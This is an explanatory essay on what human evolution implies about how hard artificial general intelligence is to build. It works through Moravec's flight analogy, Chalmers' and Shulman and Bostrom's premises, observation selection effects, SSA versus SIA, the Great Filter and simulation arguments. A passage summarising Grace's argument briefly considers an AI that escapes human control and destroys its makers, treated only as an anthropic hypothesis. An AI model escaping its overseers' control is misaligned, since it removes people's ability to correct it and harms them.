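# What human evolution can and cannot show about how hard artificial general intelligence is

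## How does human evolution enter the debate about AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how hard it is to build, and therefore about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power forecast AGI in the 2030s, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

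Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns computers, but the evolutionary argument draws on biology. Natural selection, a process without plan or foresight, produced human intelligence, and many writers have inferred that engineers, who can plan, will probably produce something comparable before long. Human evolution shows at least that the task is possible, since natural selection has already completed it once. Whether it also shows that the task is not impossibly hard depends on how natural selection works and on what "hard" means.

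### Evolution as a search

Organisms copy their genes with occasional errors, called mutations. Most mutations are harmful or have no effect, but a few help their carriers leave more offspring. Over many generations, these spread and become the starting point for further mutations. The process works like a search through possible designs, even though it has no goal. Each generation produces variants close to the present design, and the better ones persist.

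The biologist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement over a landscape. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* explains that each location in this landscape is a genetic make-up and its elevation is fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, but the population can get stuck on a local peak, where any one mutation lowers fitness, even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere.

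A design can therefore be hard to find because workable designs are very rare or because no chain of small improvements leads to them. Biologists can measure both for small problems.

*Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries* bears on how rare useful genes are. Researchers put about 100 million semi-random genes into bacteria and exposed the bacteria to a virus, and some of the genes protected their hosts. Each gene had 50 random positions, enough for something like 10^65 different proteins, so the researchers found genes that worked after sampling only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

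*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* describes simulated uphill walks over measured landscapes of gene regulation in a common gut bacterium. Only a minority of the walks reached a high peak, but that share was almost three times as large as when the researchers randomly shuffled the same measurements across the landscapes. At least these three real landscapes are therefore easier to climb than random ones.

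Nobody can draw such a map for brains, so estimates of how hard intelligence was to evolve have to rest on indirect evidence. The most obvious evidence is that intelligence did evolve.

### Moravec and the comparison with flight

An early and confident version of the argument appears in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), which treats biological evolution and human technology as two versions of one procedure: try many possibilities, select the best and combine successes from different lines. In both, the number of ways to assemble a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a search with limited resources has to proceed in stages, making small assemblies first and joining them into larger ones. Evolution did this with proteins, cells and organs. Moravec reasoned that, because both face this constraint, nature should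 not contain a device too difficult for technology, and that designing the equal of anything found in nature is "not an impossibly difficult task".

Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and within a few decades of the first successes aircraft had far surpassed them. In his view, the early pioneers mainly lacked engines with enough power for their weight, and AI was held back by its hardware in the same way. He estimated that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and he expected researchers to work out the rest by experiment once computers were fast enough.

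In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) even used the history of life to predict when truly smart machines would arrive. He counted roughly 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, a similar span from worms to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million from there to humans. Technology had reached electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent" machines by 1980, so by analogy truly smart machines were due by 2010. They did not arrive by then, and the method had given little reason to expect them to. Regular spacing between milestones in one history is not evidence of regular spacing in another, and Moravec chose the milestones in both.

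The argument met with doubts from the start. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the AI ideas of the time might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. This is a serious problem for the flight comparison, because a better engine only helps someone who already has a workable wing. The note also points out that a designer can reach some designs that evolution cannot. This is a reason not to copy nature's methods, but it does not weaken the claim that engineers can match nature's results.

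The comparison works better against pessimists who think a long evolutionary history implies a long engineering project. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* parodies this argument by applying it to flight. In the parody, evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so people should not expect to build a flying machine quickly.

### The argument in premises

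The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises. In the version that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out, it runs roughly as follows:

- (i) Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- (ii) If evolution produced it, humans can produce human-level AI before long.
- (iii) Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are events such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The argument for (ii) is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so intelligent beings should in principle be able to produce the same result much faster.

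Chalmers saw that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed outside help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To make these objections explicit, he suggested inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. Someone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky must then reject (i), and (ii) becomes easier to accept. This makes the argument's structure clearer, but the question of luck is now part of (i), which most readers will accept without examining it closely.

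Two years later Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave that question a premise of its own. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, also separated two arguments that are easy to run together. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
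3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then AGI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If AGI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build AGI before long, by whatever method turns out to work. The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 but names a method. A genetic algorithm is a program that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions much as natural selection does with organisms. In place of premises 3 and 4 this argument has one premise about hardware, here labelled 3E:

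- 3E. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale and with genetic algorithms, all the relevant optimisation that natural selection performed in human ancestry.

If so, people will be able to evolve human-level intelligence in software, whether or not they understand how it works.

Premise 3 needs support that evolution cannot supply. Shulman's slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. If engineers generally search better than evolution does, the difficulty evolution faced is an upper bound on the difficulty they face. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this judgement about engineers has to come from outside the argument. They add that enough optimism about engineers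 makes the argument superfluous, because if engineers can solve even the problems that defeat blind search, evolution's example is not needed to show that they can succeed. The argument therefore matters only to moderate optimists, who trust engineers to repeat whatever evolution did without freakish luck, but not to do much more.

Both arguments fail if premise 2 is false, and Shulman and Bostrom state what is at stake there as a choice between two hypotheses.

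Under the *non-hard intelligence* hypothesis, many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Human-level intelligence would also develop on most planets with life.

*Hard intelligence* is the hypothesis that workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads up to human-level performance. Under this hypothesis, evolution finds such an algorithm only by extraordinary luck, on 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

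These are the two kinds of difficulty from Wright's landscape, applied to a whole planet. The 10^1000 in the second hypothesis is a deliberately extreme number that nobody has measured. If it were close to correct, engineers would learn very little from evolution's success, and a computer that accurately simulated one planet's history would almost certainly not produce intelligent life.

### Why the fact of human evolution does not settle it

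The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth, the only planet anyone has examined closely, does not refute the view that intelligence is hard to evolve, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had evolved. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), begins with a fishing example of this kind of selection effect. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot catch smaller fish, the catch is not evidence that the pond has none, since it would have looked the same either way.

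Human existence is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. If intelligence is not hard to evolve, most planets with life produce a species that looks into its past and finds that it evolved. If intelligence is hard to evolve, almost none do, but the species on those rare planets find the same thing. A larger sample would not help. The *Primer* gives the example of humans asking every intelligent species whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. All would answer yes, and without knowing how many planets there are or how many species had answered, humans would learn nothing about the odds.

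Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows exactly where the inference breaks down. In the form that compares two hypotheses, which *5.6 Updating odds* from the University of Dundee sets out, it reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A companion page, *5.9 Doping posterior odds*, uses a drug test as an example. One athlete in 50 is doping, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. A positive result is 19 times as probable for an athlete who dopes as for one who does not. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 49, so a positive result raises the probability of doping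 from 0.02 to about 0.28, and the athlete is still more likely to be clean.

We can now replace the athlete with the two hypotheses about intelligence. The evidence is that the observers asking the question find that they evolved. On this way of counting, that evidence has probability 1 under both hard and non-hard intelligence, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The evidence should therefore leave a person's odds unchanged, whether they started at even odds or at a million to one in either direction. The selection effect cancels the support that non-hard intelligence seemed to have, but it doesn't support hard intelligence.

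Other evolved abilities do not have this problem. Suppose echolocation, which bats use to navigate by sound, exists either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and that the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Observers could have evolved without echolocation, so its presence on Earth is 100 times as probable on the second hypothesis, and Shulman and Bostrom calculate that the odds become 100 to 1 in that hypothesis's favor. An engineer can reasonably conclude that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve. The same is true of flight, which evolved separately in birds, bats and insects, none of them ancestors of humans. Moravec's analogy therefore compares flight, for which the inference from nature works, with human intelligence, for which it may not.

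The *Primer* states that the cancellation holds only if intelligent life is likely to arise somewhere under both hypotheses. The existence of observers is evidence against any theory on which the whole cosmos would probably contain none. If the odds of intelligence evolving are 1 in 10^1000, it is likely to arise only in a universe enormously larger than the visible part, which contains about 10^80 atoms and far fewer planets. Some cosmologists take such universes seriously. A sceptic who rejects them can quickly dismiss the extreme figure, but cannot dismiss a milder one, such as 1 in a billion, on these grounds.

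Some philosophers also reject the likelihood ratio of 1. They hold that the fact to explain is that intelligence evolved on *this* planet in particular, which is more probable if intelligence is not hard. The *Primer* disagrees. In a reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers conceded that luck that would normally count as improbable need not count as improbable here. He still found the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but preferred to give it "a secondary role" behind the case for copying the brain directly, which does not depend on how likely brains were to evolve.

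Premise 2 is therefore the most open to challenge, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. The first is the fact that we exist, which counts differently under the two main rules for reasoning about it. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of all actual observers of your kind. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers in your situation. The second is the timing of evolution on Earth, which may reveal how many hard steps, if any, lie in the human past. A hard step is a change that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The third is the intelligence of animals on distant branches of the tree of life, which tests the premise in the same way as echolocation.

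Premise 1 looks safe, but what evolution produced is less clear if human abilities come more from accumulated culture than from better brains. Premise 3 depends on whether engineers must repeat the steps that were hard for evolution, and on whether designers do find what blind search finds. The tests for 3E are the amount of computation evolution used and the record of artificial evolution so far. Premise 4 requires turning a judgement about difficulty into a date.

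## Is our own existence evidence that intelligence evolves easily?

Whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, anyone who asks the question will find that they evolved, so this observation doesn't favor either hypothesis. A reader might object that they know something more specific, that they themselves exist, and that this seems likelier in a universe with many observers than in one with few. Philosophers disagree about whether that should count as evidence, depending on which of the two rules they accept.

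Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you treat yourself as a random member of your *reference class*, a set of actual observers that might include all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives extra weight to hypotheses under which more observers are in your situation. Shulman and Bostrom apply it on top of SSA and call the combination SIA.

### The coin toss

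Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and see that the number on your door is 10 or lower. How probable is heads?

Under SSA, you start at even odds. Before you see your room number, everyone in the reference class is in your position whichever way the coin fell, so your existence is not evidence for either outcome. Finding that you are in one of the first ten rooms favors heads, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin fell heads, but only 1% of people are if it fell tails. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, so the odds become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101.

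Under SIA, you should think tails 100 times as probable as heads before you see your room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people who could be you. The room number then favours heads by a factor of 100, so you end at even odds.

| | Before you see the room number | After you see that it is 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | even odds | 100 to 1 for heads |
| SIA | 100 to 1 for tails | even odds |

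Shulman uses a radio show example to make SIA's first step more intuitive. The presenter tosses a coin, then rings one random number from the directory on heads and a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, you should clearly favour tails. SIA treats existing like getting the call. The obvious worry is that people in the directory exist whether or not their phones ring, but there are no people waiting to learn whether they will exist.

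SSA has its own weakness, because its answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who have found themselves in rooms 1 to 10, then all its members share your situation on either outcome, and SSA leaves you at even odds. SIA gives the same answer whichever class you choose, because a wider class gets more weight for having more members, but you are a smaller share of it, and the two effects cancel exactly. To apply SIA, you take the ordinary probability of each possible world, multiply it by the number of observers in that world who could not tell their situation from yours, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

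### Evolution under SSA

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA gives the likelihood ratio of 1 from the previous section, so our existence does not help us decide whether intelligence is hard to evolve. The same goes for anything that intelligence requires. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems, or even the layout of the Solar System could have depended on extraordinary luck.

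This neutrality has a lower limit, which Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, worked out exactly. Their method combines SSA-style sampling with the requirement that the observer exist in the first place. Suppose the universe has N places where life could arise, and observers appear at each with probability q. The support that our existence gives to a value of q is then proportional to the chance of at least one success:

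1 − (1 − q)^N

If intelligence has a chance q of evolving on each of N sites, the probability that it evolves on at least one is almost exactly 1 when q is well above 1/N, and shrinks in proportion to q when q is well below 1/N. With a million sites, the number Brewer and colleagues use for illustration, our existence supports a chance of 1 in 100 and a chance of 1 in 10,000 equally well, but supports a chance of 1 in a billion about a thousand times less. The real number of sites may be far larger, in which case our existence would rule out even less.

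The neutrality also depends on leaving simpler animals out of the class. Katja Grace notes in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* that if the class includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA favours smaller obstacles between their stage and ours. Suppose it includes every animal with a nervous system, on every planet. If intelligence is non-hard, human-level observers are a small minority of the class. If it is hard, their share is something like 10^1000 times smaller, and you would be extremely unlikely to find yourself among them. SSA would then favour non-hard intelligence by nearly as much as SIA does. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this by using classes such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". That is a natural choice, since only intelligent beings can wonder how hard it was for them to evolve, but SSA does not require it.

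### Evolution under SIA

Non-hard intelligence implies up to 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as hard intelligence does. Under SIA, someone who began at even odds should therefore now think non-hard intelligence up to 10^1000 times as probable. Evidence from biology could hardly change this conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that everything else we know makes *hard* intelligence a trillion trillion (10^24) times as probable. That would only reduce the factor of 10^1000 to 10^976, so a believer in SIA should still be almost certain that intelligence is not hard.

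SIA-style reasoning has just as strong an effect when a person spreads their belief over the whole range between the two extreme hypotheses. Brewer and colleagues applied a closely related rule to a hypothetical reasoner who knows nothing about astronomy and gives every power of ten the same prior probability, both for the chance that life arises at a site and for the chance that life leads to conscious observers. After weighting by the number of chances to exist, this reasoner is 99.9% sure that the first chance is above 1 in 1,000, and just as sure about the second. Brewer and colleagues take it as a reason to reject the rule that someone could reach this conclusion without ever having seen the sky, and the usual objection to SIA is much the same.

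SIA counts only observers in our situation, and we know more about our situation than just that we are in it. Premise 2 of the evolutionary argument may therefore need more support than SIA alone, even though it seems to follow almost directly from SIA.

For one thing, we live on an old planet. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if intelligence evolved very quickly and reliably, most civilisations would find themselves on much younger planets. A toy model shows how this works. Suppose that a civilisation has a constant chance λ of arising in each billion years on a planet with life. The number of planets that get their first civilisation at about age t is then proportional to

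λe^(−λt)

For t = 4.5 billion years, this is largest when the average wait, 1/λ, is also 4.5 billion years. If the average wait were ten times shorter, there would be about 800 times fewer planets like ours than at the peak, because nearly all would have produced their civilisations long before. If it were ten times longer, there would be only about four times fewer. SIA therefore counts more strongly against intelligence being very easy to evolve than against it being moderately difficult. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude, without using the model, that SIA seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and evolves on many living planets but not all. SIA still disfavours hard intelligence by an enormous factor.

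### The empty sky

We also see no sign of other intelligent life. If it were common, some of it might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve, or at least made itself visible. The economist Robin Hanson used the term *Great Filter* for whatever barriers stop lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that Hanson divided this route into nine steps, any of which could be the main barrier. Candidates include the origin of life, which we have already passed, and self-destruction by technology, which may lie ahead.

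The filter has to be very strong if even a few civilisations would spread without stopping. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled self-copying probes that travel outwards for ever and leave no room for new observers behind them. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes would have filled half the universe by now if one star in 10^17 had ever launched them. Near the speed of light, one star in 10^20 would have been enough. These figures assume that only the expansion of the universe slows or stops the spread, and many people would dispute that.

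SIA strongly affects where we should expect the filter to lie. Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an essay based on interviews with Shulman, reduces the problem to the probability that a star produces a civilisation at our level and the probability that such a civilisation then spreads between galaxies. We see no sign of civilisations that have spread this way, so the product of the two must be tiny. Suppose it is 10^-10, and that the first number is equally likely to be any power of ten from 10^-10 to 1. Under SIA, each tenfold increase in the first number makes a hypothesis ten times as probable, because ten times as many civilisations reach our stage. About 90% of the probability then falls on values above 0.1. For those values, the second number must be below 10^-9, so almost the whole filter lies ahead of us.

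This is Grace's argument, and it is strong enough to outweigh considerable prior doubt. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, someone gives only a 0.1% probability to explanations that let observers like us evolve reliably, such as the impossibility of space travel. After applying SIA, they should greatly prefer those explanations to the rarity of intelligence. The same reasoning can also affect beliefs about engineering. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, describe someone who thinks civilisations are equally likely to be able to expand at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. Given SIA and the possibility of expanding civilisations, this person should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilisations at our stage.

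Hanson accepted Grace's point and called it "important if depressing". In *Beware future filters*, he calculated that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead, our star has less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonisation. *SIA won't doom you*, a reply by an early convert who changed sides, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Timing matters because an empty sky is less surprising if civilisations have only recently begun to appear. This objection is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but SIA would still favour whatever history puts the most civilisations in our position.

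In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace then applied the argument to an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe. If that is our future, our star will have passed the entire Great Filter, so the whole filter must lie in earlier steps and very few civilisations can have reached our stage. Under SIA, the hypothesis becomes less likely by a factor equal to the extra filter it places in our past, which could be as large as ten billion with Xu's figures. An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would not explain the empty sky, since the AI itself would be visible.

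SIA therefore implies that human-level intelligence evolves easily, which suggests that it is not terribly hard to build. It also implies that anything we build is unlikely to spread through space. These conclusions are compatible, because an AGI could match humans at every task and never leave the Solar System. Shulman and Bostrom add that the strength of Grace's conclusion depends on how plausible one finds other explanations of the filter. If interstellar travel is impossible, for example, the sky will be empty however capable AI becomes.

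Kipping offers another way to reconcile SIA with the silence. Civilisations may be fairly common and some may spread, but not to our region. If observers arise in proportion to the rate λ at which probes are launched, the number in regions the probes have not reached is proportional to λe^(−kλ), where k is a constant. This formula, the same as the one for the age of our planet, peaks when about 63% of the universe has been filled. But Kipping treats the share of civilisations that launch probes as fixed. If that share is also uncertain, Grace's argument applies again, and SIA favours a small share.

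### Simulated observers

All of this assumes that the old, empty galaxy we see is real. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument is a reason to doubt that. Its conclusion is that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours nearly always die out before they can simulate large numbers of conscious minds, civilisations that can do so almost never simulate people like their ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

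Without SIA, a person can accept the argument and still reject the third option. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas reports that Bostrom gives only about a one-third probability to simulated people greatly outnumbering the rest. With SIA, even a small initial probability grows until it dominates. Xu compares a scenario in which civilisations are common but never expand with one in which a civilisation spreads across galaxies and runs simulations. He supposes that the second would contain, per galaxy, a trillion times as many simulated observers in our apparent situation as the first would contain real ones. SIA then favours the second scenario by a trillion to one.

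This reverses the conclusion about the filter. Large-scale simulation takes a great deal of computing, and civilisations that never leave home cannot supply much of it. If every civilisation fails to expand, there are therefore fewer observers like us, so SIA no longer favours a filter ahead of unsimulated civilisations. Shulman and Bostrom say that Grace's argument against expecting AI that expands into space is then arguably moot. They also see independent support for expecting advanced AI, since it would make huge simulated populations easier to create. But a believer in SIA must then think that we are almost certainly simulated. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA, and argue only that those who use it to predict doom should accept all its implications.

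Simulations also change how easily we should expect intelligence to evolve under SIA. The number of simulated observers depends on how much of the universe's usable matter and energy civilisations have claimed. Once they have claimed nearly all of it, making intelligence more common adds almost no observers. Colonisation is fast compared with the time a civilisation takes to evolve, so Xu estimates that roughly one expanding civilisation in each region one civilisation could reach is enough to get to that point.

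For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA still gives a negligible probability to intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but allows it to be "some orders of magnitude more difficult than once per solar system". At odds of 1 in 10^1000, nearly all the resources for creating observers would go unclaimed, which would not happen at far better odds.

"Some orders of magnitude" could be a great many. In Kipping's model, one launch per 10^17 stars fills half the universe by the present day. If civilisations that spread like this also ran simulations, and if most civilisations spread, then intelligence could be about 17 orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system without this being much less probable under SIA. Some of that rarity might come from a shortage of suitable planets or from the origin of life, neither of which need make AI harder to design. But some might come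 from the difficulty of evolving intelligent brains, and evolution's success would be little encouragement to an engineer who needed one-in-a-million luck, let alone one in 10^17. With simulations taken into account, SIA therefore supports premise 2 much more weakly than the factor of 10^1000 suggests. Even a believer in SIA has reason to look at the timing of evolution and the intelligence of other animals, and under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, there is little other evidence.

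## Can the dispute between the two sampling rules be settled or avoided?

Under SIA, our existence strongly favours the view that intelligence is not hard to evolve, but under SSA it can be neutral. This difference matters because there is no decisive reason to discard either rule, and each leads to conclusions that its critics find absurd.

### The cost of SIA

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) regard it as close to a refutation. Physicists have narrowed the candidate theories of everything to two and have no reason to prefer either. One theory implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher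 tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because under SIA the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories were equally probable beforehand, but suggested that they might not be. If a stranger asks you for a dollar today and promises you ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he promises ten million. Your trust must therefore shrink at least as fast as the promised sum grows. Perhaps the initial probability of a theory should also shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the boost from SIA.

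Bostrom and Ćirković answered with a version in which both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one theory gives it a trillion times the density of observers, so a penalty for size makes no difference. The philosopher bets on the denser theory and loses. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, so the philosopher still thinks the denser theory is a million times as probable as its rival, and bets again. A penalty on the number of observers would prevent this, but it would also cancel SIA altogether.

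The question about evolution has the same form as this version. The two hypotheses, that intelligence is hard to evolve and that it isn't, differ in how densely observers are scattered through the universe, not in how big the universe is. Anyone who thinks the physicists should run their experiment and believe the result should be wary of using SIA to override the biological evidence.

*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that SIA also implies, with probability 1, that the universe is infinite, unless an infinite universe is logically impossible. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a recent defence of SIA in *Synthese*, accepts this and argues that SIA even supports the existence of every possible person. It adds that in an infinite universe the same number of people exist whether the Great Filter comes early or late. Likewise, if there are infinitely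 many observers whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, SIA's factor of 10^1000 is undefined without a way to compare infinite populations. Comparing their densities would restore the factor, but that is an extra assumption.

### The cost of SSA

SSA's best-known unwelcome consequence is the Doomsday Argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised and the philosopher John Leslie developed. In Olum's version, about 60 billion people have been born so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion, because humanity dies out fairly soon, or 200 trillion. If you are a random member of all humans, past and future, being born this early is 1,000 times as probable with a total of 200 billion as with 200 trillion. Someone who gave early extinction a probability of 1% should therefore raise it to about 91%.

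SIA removes this effect, just as it restored even odds in the coin toss. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that it does not remove the effect completely. After averaging over the ways observers might be spread through space, Simpson found that a preference for more observers in total does not change the number of observers to expect locally. He estimated the risk of a global catastrophe at about 0.2% a year under either rule.

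Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, described a stranger consequence of SSA. Adam and Eve, the only humans, know that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Under SSA, they are very unlikely to be the first two of billions of people, so Adam can confidently expect the deer. Bostrom argued that this confidence gives Adam no power over the deer, and that sound reasoning can mislead people in very unusual positions. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that Adam's confidence is unreasonable even before anyone knows whether the deer will come.

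SSA can be presumptuous about the past as well. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, all much like us. A follower of SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, because we would be unlikely to come so late if that many people had lived before us.

These results depend on the reference class, and no rule determines what belongs in it. Olum varies the coin toss from the previous section so that heads produces ten humans, and tails produces ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, heads is almost certain, and if they are not, the odds are even. The probability you assign to heads therefore depends on your view of chimpanzees' mental capacities, even though you already know that you are human.

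Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA, and they use this freedom to argue that nobody has to accept the Doomsday Argument, because the reference class can vary with a person's information and moment in time. For evolution, though, this freedom also lets followers of SSA reach different conclusions depending on whether they include simpler animals in the reference class.

The underlying disagreement is about whether to count people who might have existed but never did. If God created both the small and the large group of rooms, everyone would agree that you were probably in the large one. Olum thinks you should reason the same way when a coin decides which one group will exist. Defenders of SSA think the calculation should include only people who actually exist. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, which is one reason to look for a method that doesn't start by choosing between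 the two rules.

### Conditioning on every memory

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) proposed dropping both rules and applying the ordinary principle that you should use all your evidence, including every memory you have. This method needs no reference class. Your evidence is that someone with exactly your memories exists somewhere. "Non-indexical" means that you leave out the further fact that you are that person.

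In practice, Neal's method nearly always agrees with SIA. If each neuron stores a single bit, brains can hold about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories. Neal generously estimates that the observable universe could have held about 10^42 observers. A duplicate of you is therefore extremely improbable, and the chance that at least one person has your memories rises in proportion to the number of people who might have had them. The same would be true in a universe of 10^1000 planets, so by extension the method favours non-hard intelligence by roughly the same factor as SIA.

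In an infinite universe, someone with your memories exists whatever else is true, so you can't learn anything about evolution from the fact that you exist. But you can't learn anything from your scientific observations either, because somebody somewhere has made every possible observation. For now, Neal proposes ignoring infinity, as everyone does in daily life.

Neal's best argument is a thought experiment in which a dozen beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, including the Sun, and would live there whether or not any planet had inhabitants. When the Sun's star-beings discover humans, they gain excellent evidence that intelligent life on planets is common, since otherwise the Sun's planets would probably have had none. The star-beings and humans then share what they know until both have the same information. A human who follows SSA, with a reference class of planet-dwellers,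 still holds that the discovery is no evidence about how common such life is. It is odd for two parties with the same evidence and the same prior beliefs to disagree.

Neal admits that this does not refute SSA. Humans and star-beings can agree if both use a reference class that includes them all. But the star-beings must then start by favouring a universe with few planet-dwellers, only because they would be less unusual in it. This reasoning resembles the Doomsday Argument, so the example should persuade only those who already reject such reasoning.

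When Neal let civilisations interfere with each other, the support for common intelligence stopped growing without limit. The chance that someone with your memories exists is then proportional to

p × e^(−fpV)

Here p is higher the more easily intelligent species arise, and fpV is the number of other species that would by now have settled the Earth or shown themselves to us. The formula peaks when fpV is 1.

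Neal also calculated what this means for one step on the way to intelligence, such as the evolution of multicellular life. In the example, the average estimate of the chance that this step happens is initially 11.1%. Conditioning on your memories raises it to 13.7% if there is no interference, but leaves it at 11.1% if interference is strong. The change is small because Neal's formula divides the adjustment among many factors according to how uncertain each one is, and the example assumes that the chance of this step is known to within a factor of about six. A step whose chance might be anywhere between 1 and 10^-1000 would receive nearly all of the adjustment, so the method still counts heavily against the most extreme forms of hard intelligence.

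### Judging the evidence before it happened

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, tries to get a similar result about the origin of life without either sampling rule. Whitmire asks how probable life on Earth was before it arose, and objects to giving it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis merely because we know that it exists. If we treated every known fact that way, none could support a theory, yet Einstein rightly counted the known shift in Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity.

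The probability that life would begin on Earth was close to 1 if life usually takes much less time to begin than a planet stays habitable, and below 1 in 10 if it usually takes much longer. If these two hypotheses start at even odds, the existence of life on Earth makes the first, or easy, hypothesis more than 91% probable. Whitmire ignores intermediate cases because processes that depend on different physics rarely have similar timescales. For example, of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of one year.

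Whitmire compares this with your own conception. Suppose a couple has an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it. If half of all couples use it, you can be 99% sure that your parents did not use it.

This works because both kinds of couple exist in the same world, and most people come from the kind that conceives easily. But Whitmire's hypotheses are about all Earth-like planets at once, so the proper comparison is between a world where every couple conceives easily and one where every couple almost always fails. If there are enough couples, both worlds produce children, and all of those children find that their parents succeeded.

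Whitmire is right that known facts can be evidence, but the selection effect is a separate problem. Astronomers could have measured a different orbit for Mercury, whereas nobody on Earth could have found the Earth lifeless. Judging the odds in advance means singling out the Earth before anything lived there. Neal's star-beings could do that because they would have been watching whether or not life arose, but if we do it, we assume what critics of SIA deny.

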